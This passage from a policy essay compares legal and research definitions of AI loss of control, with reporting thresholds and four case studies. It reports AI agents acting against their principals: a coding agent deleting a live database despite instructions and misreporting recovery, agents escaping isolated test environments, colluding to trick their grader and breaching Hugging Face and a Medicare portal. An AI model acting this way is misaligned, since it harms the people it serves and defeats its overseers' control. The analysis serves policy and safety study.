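0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and 0.9 × 40 = 36.

Under the legal definition, only the first model can pose a catastrophic risk, and only if a 1% chance is "material", which the company has to judge for itself. The company could reasonably worry more about the second model, even though that model falls outside the definition.

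### What a company must report

After something has gone wrong, the law requires a report if the event is a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

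SB 53 does not define "loss of control". A company's lawyer could borrow the EU Code's broad definition or the International AI Safety Report's much narrower one. The choice matters less than it might because the law's loss-of-control provision applies only when there is death or injury. Under either definition, the company does not have to report an escape that hurts nobody, unless the model also deceived its developer or caused enormous damage.

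Deception is the only one of the four that can trigger a report before anyone suffers harm. But it doesn't cover a model that openly refuses to stop, and the developer has to judge whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk.

The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell "an authority" within 24 hours. The law doesn't name this authority, which only has to be appropriate to the nature of the incident and may be a law enforcement or public safety agency. So the developer has to work out which agency should handle the incident when it has the least time to do so. If an AI agent is interfering with a city's water supply, the developer might call the police, the FBI, the federal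 cybersecurity agency or the state health department, and could defend any of these choices.

The 24-hour duty is also weak because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent has escaped and is breaking into a hospital's network, but hasn't yet injured anyone or deceived anyone at the company that built it. The danger is imminent, but the deadline doesn't apply because the situation fits none of the four descriptions.

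The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and, from January 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year. It may pass reports on to other agencies, the governor or the federal government. It can't fine anyone, because only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and these apply only to the large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report but faces no penalty under this law if it doesn't.

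SB 53's whistleblower protections define "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do. The definition covers foundation models of any size and includes thefts of model weights that damage only property. An employee whose job is to prevent such thefts can therefore qualify for protection, even though her employer would not have to report one.

### Just above and just below the line

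The hypothetical cases below show how the death and dollar thresholds apply. None involves stolen weights or a model that deceives its developer.

| Case | More than 50 people or $1 billion? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives expert help with a nerve agent, which kills or seriously injures 50 people | No | No |
| The same attack kills or seriously injures 51 people | Yes | Yes |
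| An agent evades control and destroys data worth $950 million, hurting nobody | No | No |
| The same agent destroys data worth $1.05 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Agents evade control in three separate incidents and destroy $400 million of data each time | No, although the total is $1.2 billion | No |
| An agent evades control and one person dies as a result | No | Yes, because loss of control caused a death |

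The numerical thresholds matter most for misuse and property damage. A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, so it makes little difference whether the count is 50 or 51.

On the more natural reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, so the nerve agent attack with 50 victims would not be reportable. A regulator might still argue that the attack is reportable because a risk of mass death materialised and luck kept the toll down.

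The two numbers don't add up, either. An incident with exactly 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion in damage is below both limits. If *dᵢ* is the number of casualties in incident *i* and *mᵢ* is the damage in dollars, the line is crossed only when, for at least one incident,

*dᵢ* > 50 or *mᵢ* > 10⁹.

Ten incidents at exactly both limits would leave 500 people dead or seriously injured and cost $10 billion without ever crossing it.

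Requiring a single incident makes sense because it keeps ordinary product safety out of a law meant for disasters. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, and over several years one of them might contribute to 51 unconnected deaths, as cars and medicines do. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count incidents, and the count can determine whether an event qualifies as a catastrophe. If one agent disrupts three hospitals in a night and 20 patients die at each, that could be one incident with 60 deaths or three incidents with 20 deaths each. The developer could argue that there were three separate break-ins, and the state could argue that one agent with one fault caused all the deaths.

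### Whether the harm can be counted

Deaths are easier to count than almost anything else in this field. An official who knows nothing about AI can establish that 300 people died, and doesn't need to ask the company whether it considers that severe. The numbers are a rule in Kaplow's terms, so the state and the company don't have to argue about what "catastrophic" means. It is also harder for a developer to escape its duties by redefining the word, as it can under the Seoul commitments.

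Dollar losses are harder to count than deaths. A hospital chain might spend $700 million rebuilding its systems after an attack and lose $500 million in income while they are down. The rebuilding probably counts as damage to property. The law includes intangible property, such as data, but it isn't clear that lost income is property. If it is, the total is $1.2 billion rather than $700 million.

Counting casualties also takes time. If an attack seriously injures 40 people on Monday and another 12 fall seriously ill by Friday, it crosses the threshold on Friday, and California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it. Emergency services will have been responding for most of a week by then, so they can't use this kind of threshold to decide when to start.

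Even an exact count doesn't establish what caused the harm. Suppose the man who made the nerve agent used a chatbot, two textbooks and an online forum. The developer could argue that the chatbot's help was not at expert level, that the man could have found the same information elsewhere, or that he would have succeeded without it. Experts could test some of these claims by comparing what people achieve with and without the model, but not within 15 days. If an AI agent was involved, the company that trained the model and the company that built the agent can also blame each other.

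### The same numbers in New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the text with one modelled on California's law, and she signed the new version on 27 March 2026. It repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026).

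Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before final passage, contains the same numbers and the same four kinds of incident. The Illinois details in the table come from that version.

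| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
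| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028, for large developers |

The shorter deadline is an improvement, and so is its starting point. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a final count. Both states keep California's 24-hour reporting duty and, like California, don't name the authority that must receive the report.

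New York's office can also make rules, while California's can only accept federal reporting standards in place of its own. New York's office could use this power to explain what "loss of control" or "a single incident" means, which would prevent some disputes over what the terms cover. A bill on the New York State Senate website would also have the office set minimum standards for companies' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", moving part of the decision about acceptable risk from the companies to a public body.

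An incident reportable in all three states would have to be reported to four offices, one of which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Each may share its report with others, but none has to take the lead, and none of the three laws appears to let any office order a company to shut down a model. Lawmakers seem to have been aware of this. California's legislature found that reporting helps the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding but kept only "monitor effectively", which describes both laws more accurately.

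The states may lose even this role. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Seven ways to lose control in a Senate bill

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that takes almost the opposite approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has no threshold of harm. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

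- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes operating rules or safety limits without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough, and only the last mentions harm. A chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 has behaved contrary to its instructions. A shop's customer service bot that helps a child with algebra homework has operated beyond its intended scope. Under a literal reading, both are loss-of-control scenarios, just like a system disabling its own off switch.

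This definition would be unworkable as a trigger for emergency reports, since the recipient would get millions of them a day. The bill uses it for research instead. The Department of Energy would run a programme to test advanced systems and collect data on how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and even a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". Researchers can reasonably start with a broad definition, but if they applied this one literally, the likelihood would be close to 100% for every system, and Congress would learn nothing from the result. The department would have to choose narrower measures of its own.

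The bill would give the Department of Energy more access than any of the three states has. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill would require only participation, so a company could release a model that had done very badly in the tests. The department would recommend ways to contain the risk and, within 360 days of the bill becoming law, propose a permanent system of oversight. Congress would then have to decide who should be able to stop a release.

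### A catastrophe defined in words

Congress passed an earlier law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It defines a global catastrophic risk without using numbers, as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. An accident that injured 51 people would fall far short of this definition, so "catastrophic" in American law now covers events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

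The definition is vague, but the law gives named officials clear tasks. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must coordinate an assessment of these risks covering the next 30 years and repeat it at least every ten years. They must also add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans. The threats they must consider include accidents with emerging technologies and deliberate misuse of them.

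RAND carried out the assessment for Homeland Security and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The report treats AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and stresses how uncertain this is.

The law names the responsible officials directly, and their duty doesn't depend on an event crossing a threshold, so they could begin work without agreement on exactly how many deaths would set back civilisation. A government can therefore assign the job of studying a risk without defining it precisely. However, the officials only assess and plan, and the law gives them no authority over AI companies. Ten years between assessments is also a very long time for AI. The 2024 assessment predates every model that OpenAI has rated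 High or Critical for cybersecurity, and the law does not require another until the 2030s.

### Federal power to stop a model

Several bills from 2026 would expand the role of federal bodies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, keeps the state laws' numerical thresholds but would require companies to report any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights, even if no one was killed or injured. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. This would close the largest gap in SB 53, since officials would hear about an escaped agent before it hurt anyone. But the bill doesn't define loss of control either. With no injury requirement to narrow the term, a cautious company might report every failed stop command while a less cautious one reported almost none.

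The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is much vaguer than a casualty count, but assessors can apply it before a release.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. None of the state laws gives a public body this power. The bill comes closest to assigning a responsible institution, because the department would have authority over the system and a duty to write the rules. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and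 only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". An unreleased model that escaped from a test could fall outside the bill on both counts, the same problem that the European Commission faces with the AI Act. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and the department couldn't order a shutdown until it knew about it.

The bills would put different departments in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, while the FRONTIER Act names the Department of Commerce and the Kill Switch Act the Department of Homeland Security. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such reviews are currently voluntary. Members of Congress also disagree about which of their committees should be responsible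 for AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and will handle relations with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations. It is also to review how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks,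 jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers. Its report on the risks, the opportunities and the proper federal role is due within 120 days.

That makes Clayton responsible for advice and coordination. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the administration is not presenting the Force as a conventional regulator, and nothing in its announced remit allows it to order a company to stop a model. The remit also sets no threshold of harm at which the Force must act. Clayton emphasized competition when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may still propose that some agency be responsible for responding to a loss of control, since the review of incident reporting leads to that question. The 120 days end on 1 February 2027, a month after the laws in New York and Illinois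 take effect.

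## A proposal to grade loss of control by severity and persistence

American lawmakers have either left loss of control undefined or defined it very broadly. In November 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of AI models, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which suggests grading events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop.

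Stix and colleagues first looked for an existing definition that policymakers could act on, and found none. AI researchers disagree about whether the system must be cleverer than people, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can regain control. Definitions from other industries didn't help either. In the car industry, loss of control can mean that a vehicle is turning away from its driver's intended path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition, officials may raise the alarm over trivial failures until people stop believing in the risk, or may miss the early signs of a serious failure.

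### Putting a price on twelve disasters

Stix and colleagues then reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments to find out what researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control in detail. They looked for passages that explained step by step how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They counted a passage as a loss-of-control scenario if it fitted the definition in the EU Code, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus or the Senate bill. Forty passages qualified, but only 12 described the outcome precisely enough for the team to estimate its cost.

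The proposal has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any harmful process it has already started. If an agent has released a virus, for example, people must both switch off the agent and stop the virus from spreading. The difficulty of repairing the damage afterwards doesn't count towards persistence.

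Both axes use economic cost as a stand-in. Because the costs differ so widely, a logarithmic formula converts them into scores:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, roughly the price that the researchers put on human extinction, scores 100. A cost of $1.4 billion scores

100 × 9.146 / 14.740 ≈ 62,

and $624 billion, which is marked on the graph's axis, scores

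100 × 11.795 / 14.740 ≈ 80.

The scores are easy to misread because every tenfold increase in cost adds only 6.8 points. The second sum is about 446 times the first but scores only 18 points higher. The scale also makes large errors look small on the graph. A note on the scale lists the cheapest scenario at $30 billion, while the list of estimates puts it at $3 billion, a difference of less than seven points.

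The three grades are:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience, costs less than $1.4 billion and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the event is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion figure is based on a 2011 national risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. The scores in the table come from applying their formula to their estimates.

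| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems cause blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AI systems set off a conflict in Asia | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
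| A security system locks people out of essential services | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Shutting down an economy run by AI brings decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a virus, assumed to kill 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | 100 | Strict |

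Eight scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover deviations, even though they present deviation as the lowest of its three degrees. This reading would exclude every AI failure known when they wrote.

This inference is weak because of how they chose the works. They looked for writing on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that in detail mostly write about disasters. People rarely write careful scenarios about minor failures, such as an agent ordering the wrong groceries, so disasters are overrepresented in the sample.

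The lower line is also open to question. Stix and colleagues say they chose the highest figure available, and that the same national assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent did $500 million of damage to power stations, Homeland Security might well regard it as a national-level event, but it would count as a deviation under the taxonomy.

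A bigger problem is that the grades have no separate threshold for deaths. Stix and colleagues value a life at $50,000 in their estimate for the deadliest pandemic and in one of their two estimates of the cost of extinction. At that value, $1.4 billion corresponds to 28,000 deaths, so an AI system that killed 20,000 people and damaged nothing else would be a deviation. Under California's law, 51 deaths from a single incident count as a catastrophe. The researchers never apply the $50,000 figure to smaller events and would presumably not want 20,000 deaths graded as a deviation.

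### Reading the EU Code narrowly

Stix and colleagues use the grades to compare the Code's definition with the Report's. Read literally, the Code's definition is met whenever people can't reliably direct a model, so loss of control may already be common. They mention models that cheat on tests, a coding agent that wiped a company's live database, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest. None of these meets the Report's definition, because the people involved could easily regain control, and nothing that does meet it has happened yet.

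Both definitions cover much of the middle grade. Kalra and Boudreaux describe a scenario in which an AI security system treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The scenario meets the Code's test because nobody can reliably direct the AI, and it meets the Report's because there is no clear path to regaining control while the crisis lasts. Stix and colleagues grade it as bounded because people eventually recover.

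They doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include deviations, because the concrete scenarios in the literature are all above the $1.4 billion line. Their second reason is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to propagate at scale, and a $31 purchase hardly could.

The problem with the sample also weakens the argument from the literature, and a European court would have little reason to use an American damage threshold to interpret an EU text. The argument from systemic risk is better, but signatories must assess loss of control whether or not it has the characteristics of systemic risk. They also assess it before release, when a small failure may be the only evidence that a large one is possible.

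Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", but a company that followed their narrow reading could leave the deleted database out of its loss-of-control assessment and so miss a warning. They leave for future research which deviations are warnings and how to respond to them.

### One estimate for both axes

A second axis is useful only if it can tell us something that the first one doesn't. Here it can't, because the published scenarios say too little about persistence for anyone to price it separately, and Stix and colleagues used the severity estimate again. If *s* is a scenario's severity score and *p* its persistence score, then

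*p* = *s*

for all 12 scenarios, and every point lies on the diagonal of the graph. A simple list of costs would contain the same information. The graph therefore can't show that severe events tend to be persistent, since it would look exactly the same if they weren't.

The researchers acknowledge that they reused the estimate and argue that the two measures are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. They cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. This makes a correlation plausible, but an event can easily score high on one measure and low on the other. A trading agent could lose $50 billion in ten minutes before a single command stops it, which would be very severe but not at all persistent. Another agent could hide on home internet routers for years, reappearing whenever engineers remove it, and do $20 million of damage in total. Its cost would make it a deviation,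 a grade meant for events that are easy to contain, even though nobody can get rid of it. Stix and colleagues list such mismatches as a subject for future research.

Incident responders most need to know how persistent the loss of control is. The trading agent has stopped, so its operator and the financial authorities can work out the losses over the following months. The router agent requires somebody with the power to act on equipment in thousands of homes. Gruetzemacher's distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery is much closer to persistence than to severity.

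Other researchers read the grades differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes bounded loss of control as having high severity and low persistence, whereas Stix and colleagues wrote that it is difficult to contain. An official using the first description might leave a bounded case to the developer because it should be easy to stop, while one using the second would probably send help.

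### When the loss has no starting date

Some losses of control may come on so slowly that nobody can say when they began. Stix and colleagues call this a "creeping problem". In one of their scenarios, a story by Critch and Russell, an email assistant gradually changes how people write to one another. Users become more anxious and quicker to take offence, and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern.

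To price this, Stix and colleagues assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point. That is 2.74 million people, each with extra medical costs of $2,305 a year:

2.74 million × $2,305 ≈ $6.32 billion.

The scenario is therefore bounded. If the share rose by only 0.2 points, the cost would be about $1.26 billion a year and the scenario would be a deviation. Over two years, however, the cost would be $2.5 billion, and it would be bounded again. The grade depends on a guess about anxiety and the number of years counted. Neither has much to do with whether people can still control the assistant, which its makers could probably fix with an update once they understood the problem.

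A slow case would also defeat reporting deadlines such as California's, because there may be no particular day on which anyone discovers anything.

Stix and colleagues offer their boundaries as a way to build intuitions and don't claim they are exact. They found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe, so their upper line is only illustrative. The bounded grade, between the two lines, covers costs that differ by a factor of almost 400,000. It puts the theft of $3 billion in the same category as a pandemic that kills more than two billion people. They expect others to divide this grade further, which would be necessary before a government could plan a response around it.

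### Other ways to draw the lines

RAND's July 2025 emergency-preparedness report treats loss of control as a single category, without grades. Somani and colleagues define it as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, an official can apply the definition before the damage is done, which is difficult with a cost threshold. But someone else has to decide how much control is adequate. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. They don't specify at what point a government should take over from a developer.

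The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the evidence instead of the damage. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and has warning levels from 0 to 5:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
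| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale |

The level on this scale can rise before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over measuring harm in dollars. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments and in real use, which would put the world at level 2 or higher. However, most of the levels describe the overall situation, as a terrorism threat level does. A ministry could use them to decide how much to prepare, but not to determine whether a particular runaway agent was its responsibility.

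Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, objects that researchers discuss losing control without first defining control. He bases it on setting and achieving goals, so individuals and groups can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and have long been able to. On this view, the owner of the $31 eggs did lose a little control. Chin makes the concept clearer, but an institution would still need a threshold, because it would be overwhelmed if it took on every such case.

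*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, avoids converting deaths into dollars. Its five-level severity scale has separate descriptions for physical harm, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, and harm to rights, democracy and privacy. The top level includes more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Ten of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced would reach it on cost alone. The other four levels cover events below $100 billion, which will be most of the cases that regulators see. For these events, the Apollo scale has only deviation and the bottom of the bounded grade.

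### Giving each grade an owner

Each grade could perhaps be assigned to a different institution, with the developer handling deviations, a national government handling bounded losses of control, and an international body handling strict ones. Stix and colleagues don't propose this, but parts of their argument lend it some support. They base their lower line on a threshold for national-level events. They also note that a strict loss of control would affect every country even if it began in only one, which gives each country an interest in preventing the others from causing it.

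*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar ladder for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They could report a concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in the most serious cases to a government. But according to the paper, it may be hard to define when a concern is serious enough to escalate.

Using cost to decide this would make the decision harder. Even knowing the whole story, Stix and colleagues put the cost of the security system that locked people out at between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, a 20-fold range. An early estimate during a real incident might run from $300 million to $6 billion, on either side of the $1.4 billion threshold. A developer that wanted to keep the government out would favour the low figure, and so would a ministry that didn't want the job.

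It might also be unclear which government should take over. Suppose an agent built in California runs on servers in Ireland and does $100 million of damage in each of 40 countries. The $4 billion total makes the case bounded, but no single country has lost $1.4 billion. A loss of $1.4 billion is also about 0.005% of annual output in the United States, but a tenth of annual output in a country that produces $14 billion a year.

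The top grade has the opposite problem. Nobody can respond to an irreversible loss of control after it happens, so an international body would need authority over developers beforehand, when nobody can tell whether a future failure would be strict or bounded.

Persistence would probably be a better basis for assigning owners, if someone measured it separately. The developer could remain responsible for as long as it could stop its system. If it failed to do so within an hour, say, a national authority would take over, regardless of the damage so far. Applied to the invented cases above, the rule would work like this:

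| | The developer can stop it | The developer can't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Little damage** | An agent buys eggs without permission: the developer | An agent hides on home routers: the national authority |
| **Great damage** | A trading agent loses $50 billion in ten minutes: the developer stops it and the financial regulator deals with the losses | An agent keeps blacking out a power grid: the national authority |

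This rule depends on elapsed time and a failed attempt to stop the system, both of which are easier to establish in an emergency than a cost. It would still miss the email assistant, because nobody would try to stop the assistant until they noticed the harm. Governments would also have to agree on which national authority takes over when the developer, the servers and the victims are in different countries.

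Stix and colleagues give practical advice mostly to the organisation that deploys the system, which the three grades leave out. Since researchers disagree about which capabilities lead to a loss of control, Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where an organisation uses a system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. They say it should have only the access and permissions its task requires, and that some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits. A power company can follow this advice by requiring a person's approval before an agent disconnects a substation, and it doesn't need to work out beforehand whether the blackout would cost more than $1.4 billion.

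## Four incidents classified under each definition

This section compares the definitions by applying each one to the same four real incidents, which occurred between July 2025 and July 2026. AI agents did most of the work in all four, but in one, people were directing the agents.

### A database, a spying campaign and a health portal

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs for customers. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives, and told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he found that he could. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate customers' live databases from the ones its agents work on.

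In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Its members chose the targets and presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each operation. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September. It closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

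The third incident happened in June 2026, while OpenAI was training a model. An agent collecting Australian public health data got into three government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent opened private as well as public files of general Medicare data. OpenAI's review found that the agent hadn't reached any patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

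The delay caused more anger than the files did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in November. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI had logged it by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the government, a total of 83 days. The email went to a low-level public inbox, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

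### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran them as agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no route to the open internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, and others on a research model it never intended to release. By mistake, some agents had impossible tasks.

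Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through an internal software store (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to trick the program that graded their answers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the grading worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents.

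The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The dates in that report show how many chances the company had to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents in training leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
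| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised software store offline. Testing resumes two days later |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to reach the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents collect exposed passwords and tokens and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
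| 19 July | An alert draws attention to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

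OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face, so it didn't stop it. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to many agents reaching the end of their test runs, including all the main coordinators the researchers identified. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. But on 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stored key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

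### Twenty answers

The table below applies the wording of each definition to these facts. No regulator or company appears to have published such a classification, and officials could reasonably disagree with several of the answers. The table treats every text as if it had been in force throughout, although SB 53 took effect only after the first two incidents.

Each column records something slightly different. The Seoul commitments column records whether the event showed a model at a level of risk its developer should treat as severe. The EU Code column and the shared column for the Report and the Singapore Consensus record whether people lost control. The SB 53 column records whether the developer would have to report a critical safety incident. The column for the grades that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed records whether the event was at least a bounded loss of control.

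| Incident | Seoul | EU Code | Report and Singapore | SB 53 | Apollo grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | No | Arguable | No | No | No (deviation) |
| Espionage with Claude | Arguable | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Medicare portal | No | Arguable | No | No | No (deviation) |
| Hugging Face attack | Arguable | Yes | No | Arguable | No (deviation) |

Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes. Every answer in the column for the Report and Singapore is no, because in each case somebody could have easily stopped the AI once they noticed what it was doing. The first three incidents don't qualify under SB 53 because none caused deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The Replit agent did give Lemkin false information, but the law's deception provision covers models that deceive their developer, and Lemkin was a customer.

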